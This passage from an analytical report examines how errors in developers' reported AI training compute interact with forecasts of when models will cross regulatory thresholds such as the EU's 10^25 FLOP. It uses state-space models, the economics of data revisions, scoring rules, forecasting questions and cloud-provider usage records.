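One of the six is Inflection AI's Inflection-2.5, which the company said used 40% of GPT-4's compute. On Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Epoch AI instead put Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 FLOP because it outperformed Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 10^25 FLOP. This guess is reasonable, but it determines whether the model is counted as crossing the threshold.

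Epoch AI tested its benchmark-based estimates on models whose training compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model over the European threshold.

#### A second forecast

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected how many notable models will exceed 10^26 operations. It first projects the size of the largest training run from the money invested in chips, their performance per dollar, and the length of the run. It then projects the total number of notable models and uses the pattern since 2010 to estimate how many will be close to the largest and how many far below it.

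Epoch AI found that this pattern varied a lot from year to year but showed no clear trend. Using the pattern from 2010 instead of 2017, for example, can change the projected number of models by up to a factor of two. The projection counts only models with a new training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, count as one model. A law that treated each released version as a separate model would cover more models.

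Epoch AI's median projection is about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's figures for the closest dates are 7 at the end of 2025 and 24 at the end of 2026. The medians are fairly close, but Epoch AI's scenarios for the start of 2027 range from about 10 models, if investment stalls and few companies can afford the largest runs, to about 80, if investment booms and spreads to more developers. Kumar and Manning's range of 12 to 38 is probably too narrow to cover everything that might happen, because it holds only if their assumptions do.

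Few models had clearly exceeded 10^26 by mid-2025. Epoch AI lists two with estimates above it, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it calls the Claude estimate speculative. Several others have no numerical estimate, so two is not a firm total. If Anthropic is right that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26, the number of models above that level may be growing more slowly than the medians suggest.

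### Growth trends and their breaks

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The organisation's website gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over three years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 64 and sixfold growth by 216.

This trend describes the five largest models at any time, and a company's next model may not follow it. Epoch AI notes that most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth would have led to about 56 times as much over that period. The largest models weren't always the best, so a forecast based on them would have been far too high for many of the best-performing models.

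#### GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the clearest break in the trend. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold between whole-numbered generations of GPT, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published either total.

According to Epoch AI, new methods for training models to reason, which appeared around September 2024, let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. Developers could now match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training.

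OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have taken more experiments and more data, and competitors were already ahead of OpenAI in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore did as much reasoning training as it could on a smaller model. Its total compute use probably still rose, because it used more compute for experiments.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, following the old pattern would have required about 10^27 operations of pre-training for GPT-5, and a shortage of chips was another reason not to do so. Epoch AI's Josh You told the publication that a run of that size would probably have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He didn't expect a new pre-training run that large before 2027. Kumar and Manning's median of two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026 may therefore prove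 too high, although their range includes zero.

Epoch AI expected training compute to grow again with GPT-6, probably beyond that of GPT-4.5. PC Gamer reports a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips. If these were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% utilisation, they would pass Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, in about 19 days. They would reach 10^26 in 29 days and 10^27 in about 290. Newer chips would be faster. Huang's claim makes Epoch AI's expectation plausible, but calculating the total compute would also require the length of the run.

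#### Limits on future growth

Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs, a trend that can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that the time spent training frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year. It sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, a limit developers would reach around 2027 on current trends. If run lengths then stopped growing and nothing else changed, annual growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

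Chip supply may not allow that for long. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate, if the largest training run grows fivefold a year, its share of the supply doubles every year. The leading companies can take a larger share for a while, but Epoch AI points out that once they have most of the supply, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world produces.

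The public record may already show a slowdown. In September 2026, Epoch AI's website still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released by September 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. A year of fivefold growth would have raised that figure to 2.5 × 10^27. Either growth at the top paused, or the companies with larger runs didn't disclose enough for Epoch AI to estimate them. A forecaster who can't tell which happened doesn't know the starting point or the growth rate.

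### How an undercount delays a projected crossing

If growth is steady, it is easy to work out how much an undercount delays a forecast. Let *B* be the true compute of today's largest model and *g* the factor by which the largest total grows each year. After *t* years the total is *B* × *g*^*t*, so it reaches the threshold *K* when:

t = ln(K / B) / ln g

A forecaster who relies on records that omit a share *m* starts from *B* × (1 − *m*) instead, and calculates:

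t = ln(K / (B × (1 − m))) / ln g

Subtracting the first time from the second gives the delay in years:

delay = ln(1 / (1 − m)) / ln g

*K* and *B* cancel out, so the delay is the same whether the threshold is close or far. The forecast is late, but the date of the actual crossing doesn't change.

With fivefold growth, an undercount of 30% delays the projected crossing by:

ln(1 / 0.7) / ln 5 ≈ 0.22 years, or about 2.7 months

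If the reported figure is only a third of the true one, the delay is ln 3 / ln 5, or about 8 months. Slower growth makes the delay longer, because the trend takes more time to make up for the missing compute:

| Annual growth | 20% omitted | 30% omitted | Two-thirds omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.5 months | 2.4 months | 7.4 months |
| Fivefold | 1.7 months | 2.7 months | 8.2 months |
| Fourfold | 1.9 months | 3.1 months | 9.5 months |
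| 2.5-fold | 2.9 months | 4.7 months | 14.4 months |

An error of 2.7 months is nearly six times as long as the two weeks a provider has to notify the Commission. It hardly matters to a regulator planning several years ahead, for whom uncertainty about the growth rate is probably a bigger problem.

The formula assumes that the omitted share stays constant. If later training becomes more important and developers keep failing to record it, the share will rise, and measured growth will be too slow. Suppose true compute grows fivefold a year for two years while the omitted share rises from 5% to 20%. Recorded compute will grow only about 4.6-fold a year. A forecast that extends that trend will start too low and rise too slowly, so it will predict crossings too late, and by more for thresholds that are further away.

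Uneven growth is a more serious problem. A company's training compute changes in jumps, because it releases separate models, sometimes more than a year apart. Suppose a company releases a model every 18 months. Its current model took 1.1 × 10^25 operations, but its records omit 30%, so it reports 7.7 × 10^24. The model has already crossed the European threshold, but the records won't show a crossing until the next model at the earliest, so the delay is at least 18 months, not 2.7. If the company then makes a smaller model, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5, the records may not show a crossing at all.

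An undercount can also make no difference. If the current model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the company reported 2.8 × 10^25, both figures would be above the threshold, so the date of the crossing would be correct.

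## Whether measurement error can be separated from forecast uncertainty

An undercount and an unexpected change in growth can both make a projected crossing wrong, but they look like separate problems. An auditor can search for missing records today, while nobody can inspect training that hasn't happened. The argument for treating them separately is:

1. Measurement error concerns operations that a developer has already performed.
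2. Forecast uncertainty concerns operations that nobody has performed yet.
3. No operation belongs to both groups.
4. A researcher can therefore estimate the size of each without knowing the other.

The first three statements are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The conclusion is about what researchers can learn, and they learn about future growth mostly from records of past growth. If those records are faulty, the forecast and its stated uncertainty will be faulty too.

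The argument comes closest to working for a single developer with a firm plan. A company that has booked chips for 90 days can calculate its planned compute without its earlier totals. But it still needs a utilisation figure, which usually comes from an earlier run, so an error in measuring that run would affect both the old record and the new forecast.

### How errors in the records enter a forecast

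Industry forecasts depend much more heavily on past records. The forecasts from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and Epoch AI both use Epoch AI's database of notable models, which has estimates of training compute for over 450 models. Epoch AI fits a growth trend to the estimates for 2010–2024, measures how widely the models are spread around it, and applies the same spread to future models. The spread reflects both real differences between models and errors in the estimates, so independent errors make it too wide. The effect is probably small, because compute varies by a factor of a thousand or more across the database and most errors are far smaller.

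Epoch AI's 80% intervals cover uncertainty about the price-performance of chips, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute across models, but not error in the past compute estimates. Epoch AI also tested its method on past years and found it fairly effective even five years ahead. But if the outcomes in that test came from the same database as the past estimates, compute left out of both the older and newer estimates would not have affected the result.

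Random errors can also bias a forecast upward if it starts from the largest known training run, whereas omissions bias it downward. Suppose ten models used the same amount of compute, and the typical error in each estimate is 30%. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be about 1.6 times the true figure, because the highest estimate usually has a large positive error.

### A model of true and reported compute

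Statisticians use a state-space model when they can't observe a quantity directly. It consists of one equation for how the hidden quantity changes and another for how the records relate to it. For a developer that reports one total a year, the equations could be:

x_t = x_{t−1} + g + w_t

y_t = x_t + b + e_t

- *x_t* is the natural logarithm of the true total in year *t*, and *y_t* is the logarithm of the reported total.
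- *g* is average yearly growth in logarithms. For fivefold growth it is ln 5, or about 1.61.
- *w_t* is the amount by which real growth in year *t* differs from the average. Its standard deviation is σ_w.
- *b* is the reporting bias, which stays the same every year.
- *e_t* is the random measurement error in year *t*, with standard deviation σ_e.

Taking logarithms of the earlier formula, R = T × (1 − m) × e, turns the multiplication into addition and gives the second equation. If the omitted share is 20%, *b* = ln 0.8, or about −0.22.

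Only the reported values are visible. The change from one report to the next is:

Δy_t = y_t − y_{t−1} = g + w_t + e_t − e_{t−1}

If the errors are independent of each other and of real growth, the variance of these changes (the square of their standard deviation) is:

Var(Δy) = σ_w² + 2σ_e²

Measurement error appears twice because each change involves two reports. This equation alone can't separate the two sources, since volatile growth and careless measurement could produce the same variance. The relationship between neighbouring changes supplies a second equation. If the developer overstates one year's total, the change into that year looks too large and the change out of it looks too small. The covariance, which measures how two quantities vary together, is therefore negative:

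Cov(Δy_t, Δy_{t−1}) = −σ_e²

Real variation in growth leaves no such trace, because an unusually good year doesn't make the next one worse in this model. With two equations and two unknowns, a researcher can solve for both variances:

σ_e² = −Cov(Δy_t, Δy_{t−1})

σ_w² = Var(Δy) + 2 × Cov(Δy_t, Δy_{t−1})

Random measurement error and real variation in growth can therefore be separated in principle, provided the reporting errors are independent from year to year.

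### The bias that no series can reveal

The bias *b* appears in both reports, so it cancels out of the formula for Δy_t. Suppose two developers each report 3.2 × 10^23, 1.6 × 10^24 and 8.0 × 10^24 operations in three successive years. The first has measured everything perfectly. The second has left out 20% every year, so its true totals are 4.0 × 10^23, 2.0 × 10^24 and 1.0 × 10^25. Only the second has reached the European threshold, but their reports are identical.

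More years of reports wouldn't reveal how much compute is omitted. For any series, a researcher can raise every estimated true value by 25%, assume that the reports omit 20%, and fit them exactly as well as before. A statistical program will still estimate the true totals if its user assumes that *b* is zero, but that assumption doesn't come from the data.

A change in reporting bias appears in the data only as a change in growth. If a developer leaves out a larger share of its compute each year, its reported figures could match those of a developer with complete records and slower growth. An abrupt drop might prompt questions, but it could also mean that the company trained a smaller model, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.

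### Ten years of reports

Even the random part is hard to estimate from a short record. Let σ_w be 0.4 and σ_e be 0.3, both invented. In a typical year, growth is then within a factor of about 1.5 of its average, and the report is within a factor of about 1.35 of the true total, apart from any bias. The variance and covariance are:

Var(Δy) = 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34

Cov(Δy_t, Δy_{t−1}) = −0.09

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the autocorrelation, which measures the relationship between neighbouring changes on a scale from −1 to 1. Here it is −0.26. Without measurement error, it would be zero.

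Ten annual reports provide nine changes. The standard error of an autocorrelation estimated from nine values is about 1/√9, or 0.33, which is larger than the effect of −0.26, so a researcher who found exactly that value couldn't distinguish it from no measurement error. Even without measurement error, the estimate averages −1/9, or −0.11, for nine independent changes, because the researcher has to estimate the average growth from the same nine values.

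The researcher would need about 55 changes for −0.26 to lie two standard errors from zero, which would take about 55 years at one report a year.

It matters which explanation is correct, because the two sources of variation behave differently in a longer forecast. Variation in growth accumulates, since each year's surprise adds to the last, while the measurement error in the starting figure enters only once. If average growth is known and there is no bias, a forecast four years ahead from the latest report has a standard deviation of √(4σ_w² + σ_e²). The table compares three combinations that all give the reported changes a variance of 0.34:

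| σ_w | σ_e | Autocorrelation of changes | Typical error after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0 | 0 | Factor of 3.2 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.26 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.44 | Factor of 1.7 |

Nine changes are too few to reliably distinguish even the top row from the bottom one. A forecaster who mistakes noise in the records for volatile growth will give too wide a range, and the opposite mistake will make the range too narrow.

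Average growth is easier to estimate. Most of the measurement errors cancel when the researcher adds up the nine changes, leaving only those in the first and last reports. In this example the typical error in *g* is 0.14, so the estimate for fivefold growth would usually fall between 4.3-fold and 5.8-fold.

### Simulations from ecology

Ecologists face the same problem when they try to distinguish an animal's movement from errors in tracking it. Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2016), in *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, tested whether a simple state-space model could separate the two. They simulated 200 series of 100 known true values at each of seven levels of real variation, from 0.01 to 1, and added measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.1. They then estimated the true values and the model's parameters from the noisy data alone.

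In 29.6% of the simulations, the error in the estimated hidden values was at least 50% larger than it would have been with the correct parameters. The problems were worst when measurement error was much larger than real variation, which is when researchers most need such a model. In many of the failures, the estimated measurement error was close to zero, so the method treated noisy observations as almost exact. Using series of 500 observations reduced the problems but did not eliminate them.

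Auger-Méthé and colleagues studied 15 polar bears and, for three of them, estimated almost zero error in the sea-ice data. They had no reason to think that these three had used different ice from the others, and the three had high estimates of voluntary movement, a proxy for the energy they spent. Likewise, an estimated reporting error of zero for a developer would not be evidence that its records were perfect.

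In the main set of simulations, each true value kept only 70% of the previous one before new variation was added, whereas the compute model keeps all of it. The problems were less apparent in the simpler case where the full value carries over, though some remained. Measurement error in the compute example is also smaller than real variation, which should help. But the simulations used 100 observations, ten times as many as ten annual reports would provide, so they give little reason to expect a reliable separation.

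When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fixed the measurement error σ_e at its true value instead of estimating it, the share of simulations with the large errors fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. They also suggest estimating a single measurement error for all the bears. A regulator could similarly pool reports from many developers, though this would require the developers to make errors of similar size.

#### Errors that persist

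The calculation also depends on errors being independent over time, which is doubtful for compute. A company that uses the same spreadsheet and the same assumed utilisation every year will tend to repeat its mistakes. If σ_e is still 0.3 but the errors in neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.7, the covariance of the changes shrinks from −0.09 to −0.008. A researcher who assumed independence would then estimate σ_e at 0.09, less than a third of its true value. If the correlation is perfect, the error is a constant bias and this method cannot detect it.

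*Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models of biological systems* describes the same danger in experiments on heart cells and electrochemistry. When the researchers allowed for persistent measurement errors instead of assuming independent ones, their ranges for the model's parameters became considerably wider. They say it's unclear how general this result is.

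### Revised statistics in economics

Statistical agencies publish an early estimate of a country's output and revise it as more data arrive. The output of a past quarter no longer changes, so every revision reflects a change in measurement rather than economic growth. These revisions give economists information about measurement error that a single series lacks.

A model's true training compute is likewise fixed once all training on it has ended. If the developer later revises its figure under the same counting rule, the change is a correction. Dated versions of that figure could therefore provide evidence about measurement error that totals for different models can't. A change in the estimate for an unfinished model is harder to interpret, because the developer may have changed its plans as well as corrected its records.

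Economists divide revisions into news and noise. *Modeling Data Revisions*, a paper from Colombia's central bank that cites earlier work by Mankiw and Shapiro, defines revisions as news if nobody could have predicted them from the information available at the first release. In that case, the first figure was the best possible estimate at the time. Revisions are noise if people could have predicted them, so the agency could have published a better figure with what it already knew.

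The distinction affects how much weight to give a report. Suppose an outsider knows how many chips the hypothetical developer has and, from that, expects a total of 10^25 operations, with a log standard deviation of 0.4. The developer then reports 8.0 × 10^24. If the report is the true total plus random noise with a log standard deviation of 0.3, the outsider should give it a weight of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09), or 64%, and give the initial expectation the other 36%. The best estimate is then about 8.7 × 10^24. But if the developer had already taken into account everything the outsider knows, and any later corrections would reflect only new information, the best estimate is 8.0 × 10^24.

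*Modeling data revisions* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2011) combines news and noise in one state-space model and applies it to US output growth. The model also allows for spillovers, which are correlated errors in neighbouring releases. It drops the common assumption that the true value becomes visible after a few revisions.

*Can GDP measurement be further improved?* (2018) extends this approach to two estimates of GDP, one from spending and one from income. In principle the two should be equal, so the gap between them is evidence of error. The paper shows that researchers can distinguish news from noise by modelling how the estimates are revised as well as how they move over time. The hardware and architecture methods give a similar pair of estimates for training compute.

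Revisions still don't reveal a constant bias if every version of a figure omits the same work. A developer that has revised its compute total five times may have left out the same cloud account each time. *Estimating time variation in measurement error from data revisions*, published by the Bank of England, describes the common shortcut of treating the final release as the truth. This shortcut works well if the final release is accurate, but nobody can tell how well it has worked without knowing how close that release is to the true value, which nobody does.

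### What a second measurement adds

Two measurements of the same total separate measurement error from growth more directly. Suppose a developer records both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate each year. The true total is the same in both, so it cancels when a researcher subtracts one logarithm from the other:

y_A − y_B = (b_A − b_B) + (e_A − e_B)

This difference does not depend on how fast compute is growing. If the two random errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.3, the variance of the difference is 0.18, and halving it gives σ_e² = 0.09. With ten such pairs, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.04. With ten single reports, estimating σ_e² from the covariance of neighbouring changes gives a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than σ_e² itself.

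Auger-Méthé and colleagues cite similar advice from earlier work on animal populations, where repeating the count within each survey can be more useful than surveying for more years.

But comparing the two methods reveals only the difference between their biases. If both rely on the same incomplete list of training runs, *b_A* and *b_B* are equal and cancel out. Close agreement then shows that the developer measured the listed runs consistently, but it provides no information about runs missing from the list.

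Finding the bias itself requires the true total for at least some models. An audit sample provides this if independent auditors can measure it accurately. The invented sample below covers five models:

| Model | Reported | Found by audit | Reported ÷ audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.70 |
| B | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 0.95 |
| C | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 0.80 |
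| D | 3.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 0.62 |
| E | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.00 |

The five log ratios average −0.22, so the typical report is about 80% of the true total. Their standard deviation, 0.20, is an estimate of the random error. The sample therefore gives separate values for *b* and σ_e without any model of growth.

Five audits are too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% interval for the typical ratio runs from 0.62 to 1.03, which includes 1, the value for unbiased reports. With twenty audits and the same average and spread, the interval would run from 0.73 to 0.88, and a regulator could be fairly confident that the reports were too low. The result also applies to other developers only if the audited models are representative.

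Epoch AI checked its benchmark-based estimates against models whose compute is known, which provides a small audit of outside estimates. In the seven comparisons it published, five estimates were too high and two were too low. They ranged from about half the known figure to 4.6 times it, with a geometric mean of about 1.4 times. Seven comparisons with this much variation can't establish whether the method is biased, but they do show, without any forecast of future models, that its random error is large.

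### Scoring forecasts against estimates

Forecasters judge their accuracy by comparing their predictions with outcomes. For training compute, the recorded outcome is usually a company's statement or an outside estimate, so the comparison also includes the error in that figure.

Statisticians use scoring rules to compare forecasts that state probabilities. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that when observations contain errors, proper rules favour good forecasts of the observations rather than good forecasts of the truth. The scores also depend on the quality of the observations.

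An example with the logarithmic score shows why. For a forecast with median μ and standard deviation σ, in logarithms, the score for an outcome *x* is, apart from a constant:

ln σ + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

A lower score is better. The first term penalises vague forecasts. The second penalises forecasts that are far from the outcome, more heavily if the forecaster claimed to be precise.

Suppose the true total really has a log standard deviation of 0.30 around the median that both of two invented forecasters give. Dana states 0.30, which is correct, and Lee states 0.73, which is much too wide. If the organiser of the contest doesn't know the true total and uses an outside estimate that is usually within a factor of three, with 90% confidence, the estimate adds an error with a log standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.645, or 0.67. The average scores are:

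| Forecaster | Stated σ | Scored against the true total | Scored against the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.30 | −0.70 | 1.77 |
| Lee | 0.73 | −0.23 | 0.19 |

Dana's forecast scores better than Lee's against the true total but much worse against the estimate. Lee's range is too wide for the true total but right for the estimate, since √(0.30² + 0.67²) is 0.73. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes how noise in the outcomes generally favours more dispersed forecasts, and how even a proper scoring rule may rank forecasts wrongly if their outcomes contain different amounts of noise. A forecaster who predicted models with published totals could therefore look better than an equally good one whose models had only rough estimates.

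#### Correcting the score

If the organiser knows how large the error in the estimate usually is, it can correct for it. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, give Ferro's correction for the logarithmic score. With *y* for the estimate and ω for the standard deviation of its error, the score becomes:

ln σ + ((y − μ)² − ω²) / (2σ²)

On average, the estimate's error adds ω² to the squared distance and the correction subtracts it, so Dana's average score returns to −0.70 and Lee's to −0.23. But the correction works only on average. If an estimate exactly equalled Dana's median, her corrected score would be about −3.7, far better than her forecast could score under the ordinary rule, even with a perfect outcome. The organiser would therefore need many questions before the ranking was reliable.

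Naveau and Bessac propose a different correction that varies less from question to question. It averages the forecaster's score over the possible true values, weighting each by its probability given the noisy observation. This requires knowing how the true values are distributed, which is hard to establish in a contest where the competitors disagree about that distribution.

*Properization* (2018) describes a simpler remedy, in which the organiser adds the observation error to each forecast before scoring it. Dana's range widens from 0.30 to 0.73, and Lee's widens from 0.73 to 0.99. Under the logarithmic score, Dana would average 0.19 and Lee 0.26, so Dana would win again.

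All of these corrections require ω, and none removes an unknown bias. If outside estimates were consistently 20% too low, forecasters whose predictions were also about 20% too low would score best.

#### A question about 10^27 operations

In yes-or-no questions about thresholds, the same problem appears as a difference between two probabilities. The invented developer, with a median forecast of 8.0 × 10^24 and a log standard deviation of 0.30, has a 23% chance of truly crossing 10^25. The chance that an outside estimate with an error of 0.67 will be above 10^25 is 38%. Someone who expects the organiser to resolve the question with the estimate should answer 38%, even if the question is about the model's actual training compute. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* also provides corrected scores for categorical outcomes, and its examples include forecasts of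 tornadoes and aircraft icing.

A real question has this structure. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 operations before 1 June 2027. When the question opened in September 2025, Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known run was half of that. The organisers will decide the answer as follows:

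- A developer's own statement about its training compute takes precedence.
- Without a statement, they will use Epoch AI's estimate, and wait for it if necessary.
- If Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates, they will consult experts or other research organisations.

Epoch AI's confidence grades don't affect how the question resolves. The lowest grade, "Speculative", means an estimate could be about 30 times too high or too low. An estimate of 1.1 × 10^27 with that grade would still resolve the question as "yes", even though, on that evidence alone, the true total would have a nearly even chance of being below 10^27.

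Giving priority to developers' statements can cause the opposite mistake. If a company used 1.2 × 10^27 operations but left 20% of them out, it would report 9.6 × 10^26, and the organisers would not count the model even if Epoch AI's estimate was higher. The rule is still sensible for a contest, because it is clear in advance and developers usually know more than outsiders, but it means that forecasters are predicting published figures rather than the compute actually used.

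In December 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reported a consensus of 81% for a US organisation and 55% for a non-US one. Those percentages combine beliefs about training runs, disclosure and Epoch AI's methods. A reader can't tell how much of the remaining 19% for US organisations comes from doubt that any of them will train such a model, and how much from doubt that a published figure will show it.

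Some questions state more clearly that they measure an estimate. *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large AI training runs* (2022), from the forecasting site Metaculus, asks for the highest *estimated* figure. Questions that rely on an official finding carry a different risk, which is that they may never be resolved. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would conclude that a model had used at least 10^26 operations before 2026. The crowd's probability was 90% when Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the month in which the federal reporting order ended, so the forecasters never learned whether they had been right.

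### When the combined probability is enough

A practical official might object that the distinction doesn't matter. To decide whether to notify the Commission, a provider needs the probability that the model's total training compute will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and a 25% chance has the same bearing on that decision whether it comes from poor records or uncertain plans.

The objection holds for a single decision made at a fixed moment with no chance to learn more. It fails when the provider or regulator can also investigate, because an audit reduces only measurement error, while waiting for training to finish mainly reduces forecast uncertainty.

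Take the invented developer's forecast again, with a median of 8.0 × 10^24, a log standard deviation of 0.30 for future training and 0.15 for random measurement error. The combined probability of crossing is 25%. The table gives the new probability if the developer resolves one source of uncertainty and finds that it had pushed the true total one standard deviation lower or higher than expected:

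| What the developer learns | One standard deviation lower | One standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Its measurement error, from an audit | 11% | 40% |
| Its future training, by waiting | Under 0.1% | 70% |

Waiting is much more informative here. Swapping the two standard deviations would leave the combined probability at 25%, but it would also swap the rows and make the audit the better choice. For a finished model with doubtful records, waiting would reveal nothing about the total.

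The combined probability is also harder to obtain than the objection assumes, because forecasts that predict a developer's reports well may still predict its actual compute badly. A developer could find its forecasts perfectly calibrated against its own later reports, so that models given a 23% chance of passing the threshold were reported to pass it 23% of the time. If those reports always omitted 20% of the true total, the true probability for a model like the invented one would be 50%.

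A regulator responsible for several models needs to separate measurement error from forecast uncertainty even if it can't investigate any of the models, because a shared bias affects them all. Suppose ten models have the same forecast as the invented model, without the random measurement error, and it is equally likely that all ten developers omitted 20% or that none omitted anything. Each model's probability of crossing the threshold is about 37%, the average of 23% and 50%. If the ten outcomes were independent, the chance of six or more crossings would be about 11%. Because the omission is shared, the chance is about 20%, so a regulator that treated the outcomes as independent would be nearly twice as likely as it expected to have six or more models to supervise.

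## Independent checks on reported compute

An auditor can use the records of a declared training run to check whether it took the reported 8.0 × 10^24 operations, but not whether the developer also did training that it never declared. Erben and colleagues treat reporting too little compute for a model and failing to declare the model at all as separate problems.

In the earlier equation, R = T × (1 − m) × e, checking a declared run mainly reveals *e*, the error in measuring recorded work, such as a wrong utilisation figure. It can also find hours missing from that run's log. A cloud account or whole training stage missing from the developer's list counts towards *m*, the omitted share, and an auditor can find it only with information from outside the list. A second measurement exposes an error only if it doesn't repeat the same mistake, so the source of the data matters as much as its precision.

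### Comparing the developer's own estimates

The easiest check is to ask for both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate of the same run's compute. Most of the data already exist, because the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model's training compute, training time and energy consumption, even if the model is far below the threshold for systemic risk. Erben and colleagues therefore rate this check as highly feasible. It also raises few confidentiality problems, because the regulator needs only totals and the inputs to two formulas, not code or model weights.

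The comparison is too coarse for models near a threshold. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, and they note that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of 2. To produce a tenfold gap through omission alone, a developer would have to leave 90% of its compute out of one estimate and none out of the other. Leaving 20% out of one estimate would produce a gap of only 25%, well within that factor of 2, and leaving the same 20% out of both would produce no gap.

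A regulator could add a third estimate by working out the chip-hours from the electricity used during training. This estimate is more independent if the figures come from the data centre's electricity supplier instead of the developer. But power use isn't proportional to the number of operations, so the estimate would need calibrating for each type of chip. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect fraud when the developer supplies all the inputs.

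### Cloud providers' usage records

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has records of the rental. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes that providers use these records to estimate how much compute each customer used, a practice it calls compute accounting. The simplest version applies the hardware formula to the hours rented, with an assumed utilisation. A more precise version uses measurements from the machines, such as counts of the instructions each chip executed.

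The customer's total is an upper bound for any single workload, because no one job can have used more compute than all the jobs together. A provider can therefore calculate the bound without knowing what the customer was doing. Suppose the invented developer rented all its chips from one provider, whose bills show 7.0 million hours on H100s. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, that is:

(7.0 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 2.5 × 10^25

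The strict bound is well above the European threshold, so the bills don't rule out that the model crossed it. At 40% utilisation, the total is about 10^25. The reported 8.0 × 10^24 would be correct if the developer spent 80% of the hours on this model at 40% utilisation, or all of them at 32%. The bills don't show whether one of these cases holds or the developer undercounted.

Billing records work best for showing that small customers are below the threshold. A customer that used fewer than 2.8 million H100-hours can't have performed 10^25 operations on those chips at 16-bit precision, even at full speed. But this bound covers only one provider's chips over one period.

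A provider's estimate of which customers could cross the threshold depends on the speed it assumes for each chip. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. At the H100's 16-bit speed and the same utilisation, 60,000 chips would perform almost 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. A provider that looked only at customers with at least 60,000 chips would therefore miss some that could cross the threshold.

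#### What providers already collect

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several others. They found that providers already hold much of the necessary data:

| Data | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Type of chips rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
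| Power use and network traffic across the cluster | Yes | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Activity of individual machines and chips | Some do | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Providers can't normally inspect these |

Ansari rates billing and usage records as deployable now, but says their main weakness is that they are incomplete. They don't cover chips that a developer owns, and nobody adds them up across providers.

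To work out how much of a customer's total compute went to training, the provider also has to classify the workloads. In one test, a classifier identified AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that this accuracy may not carry over to real data centres, where hardware and software vary more, and that a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large workloads, ten of which are reportable, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time on both reportable and non-reportable workloads. It would correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about 50, so about five in six flags would be false. Ansari adds that researchers haven't systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

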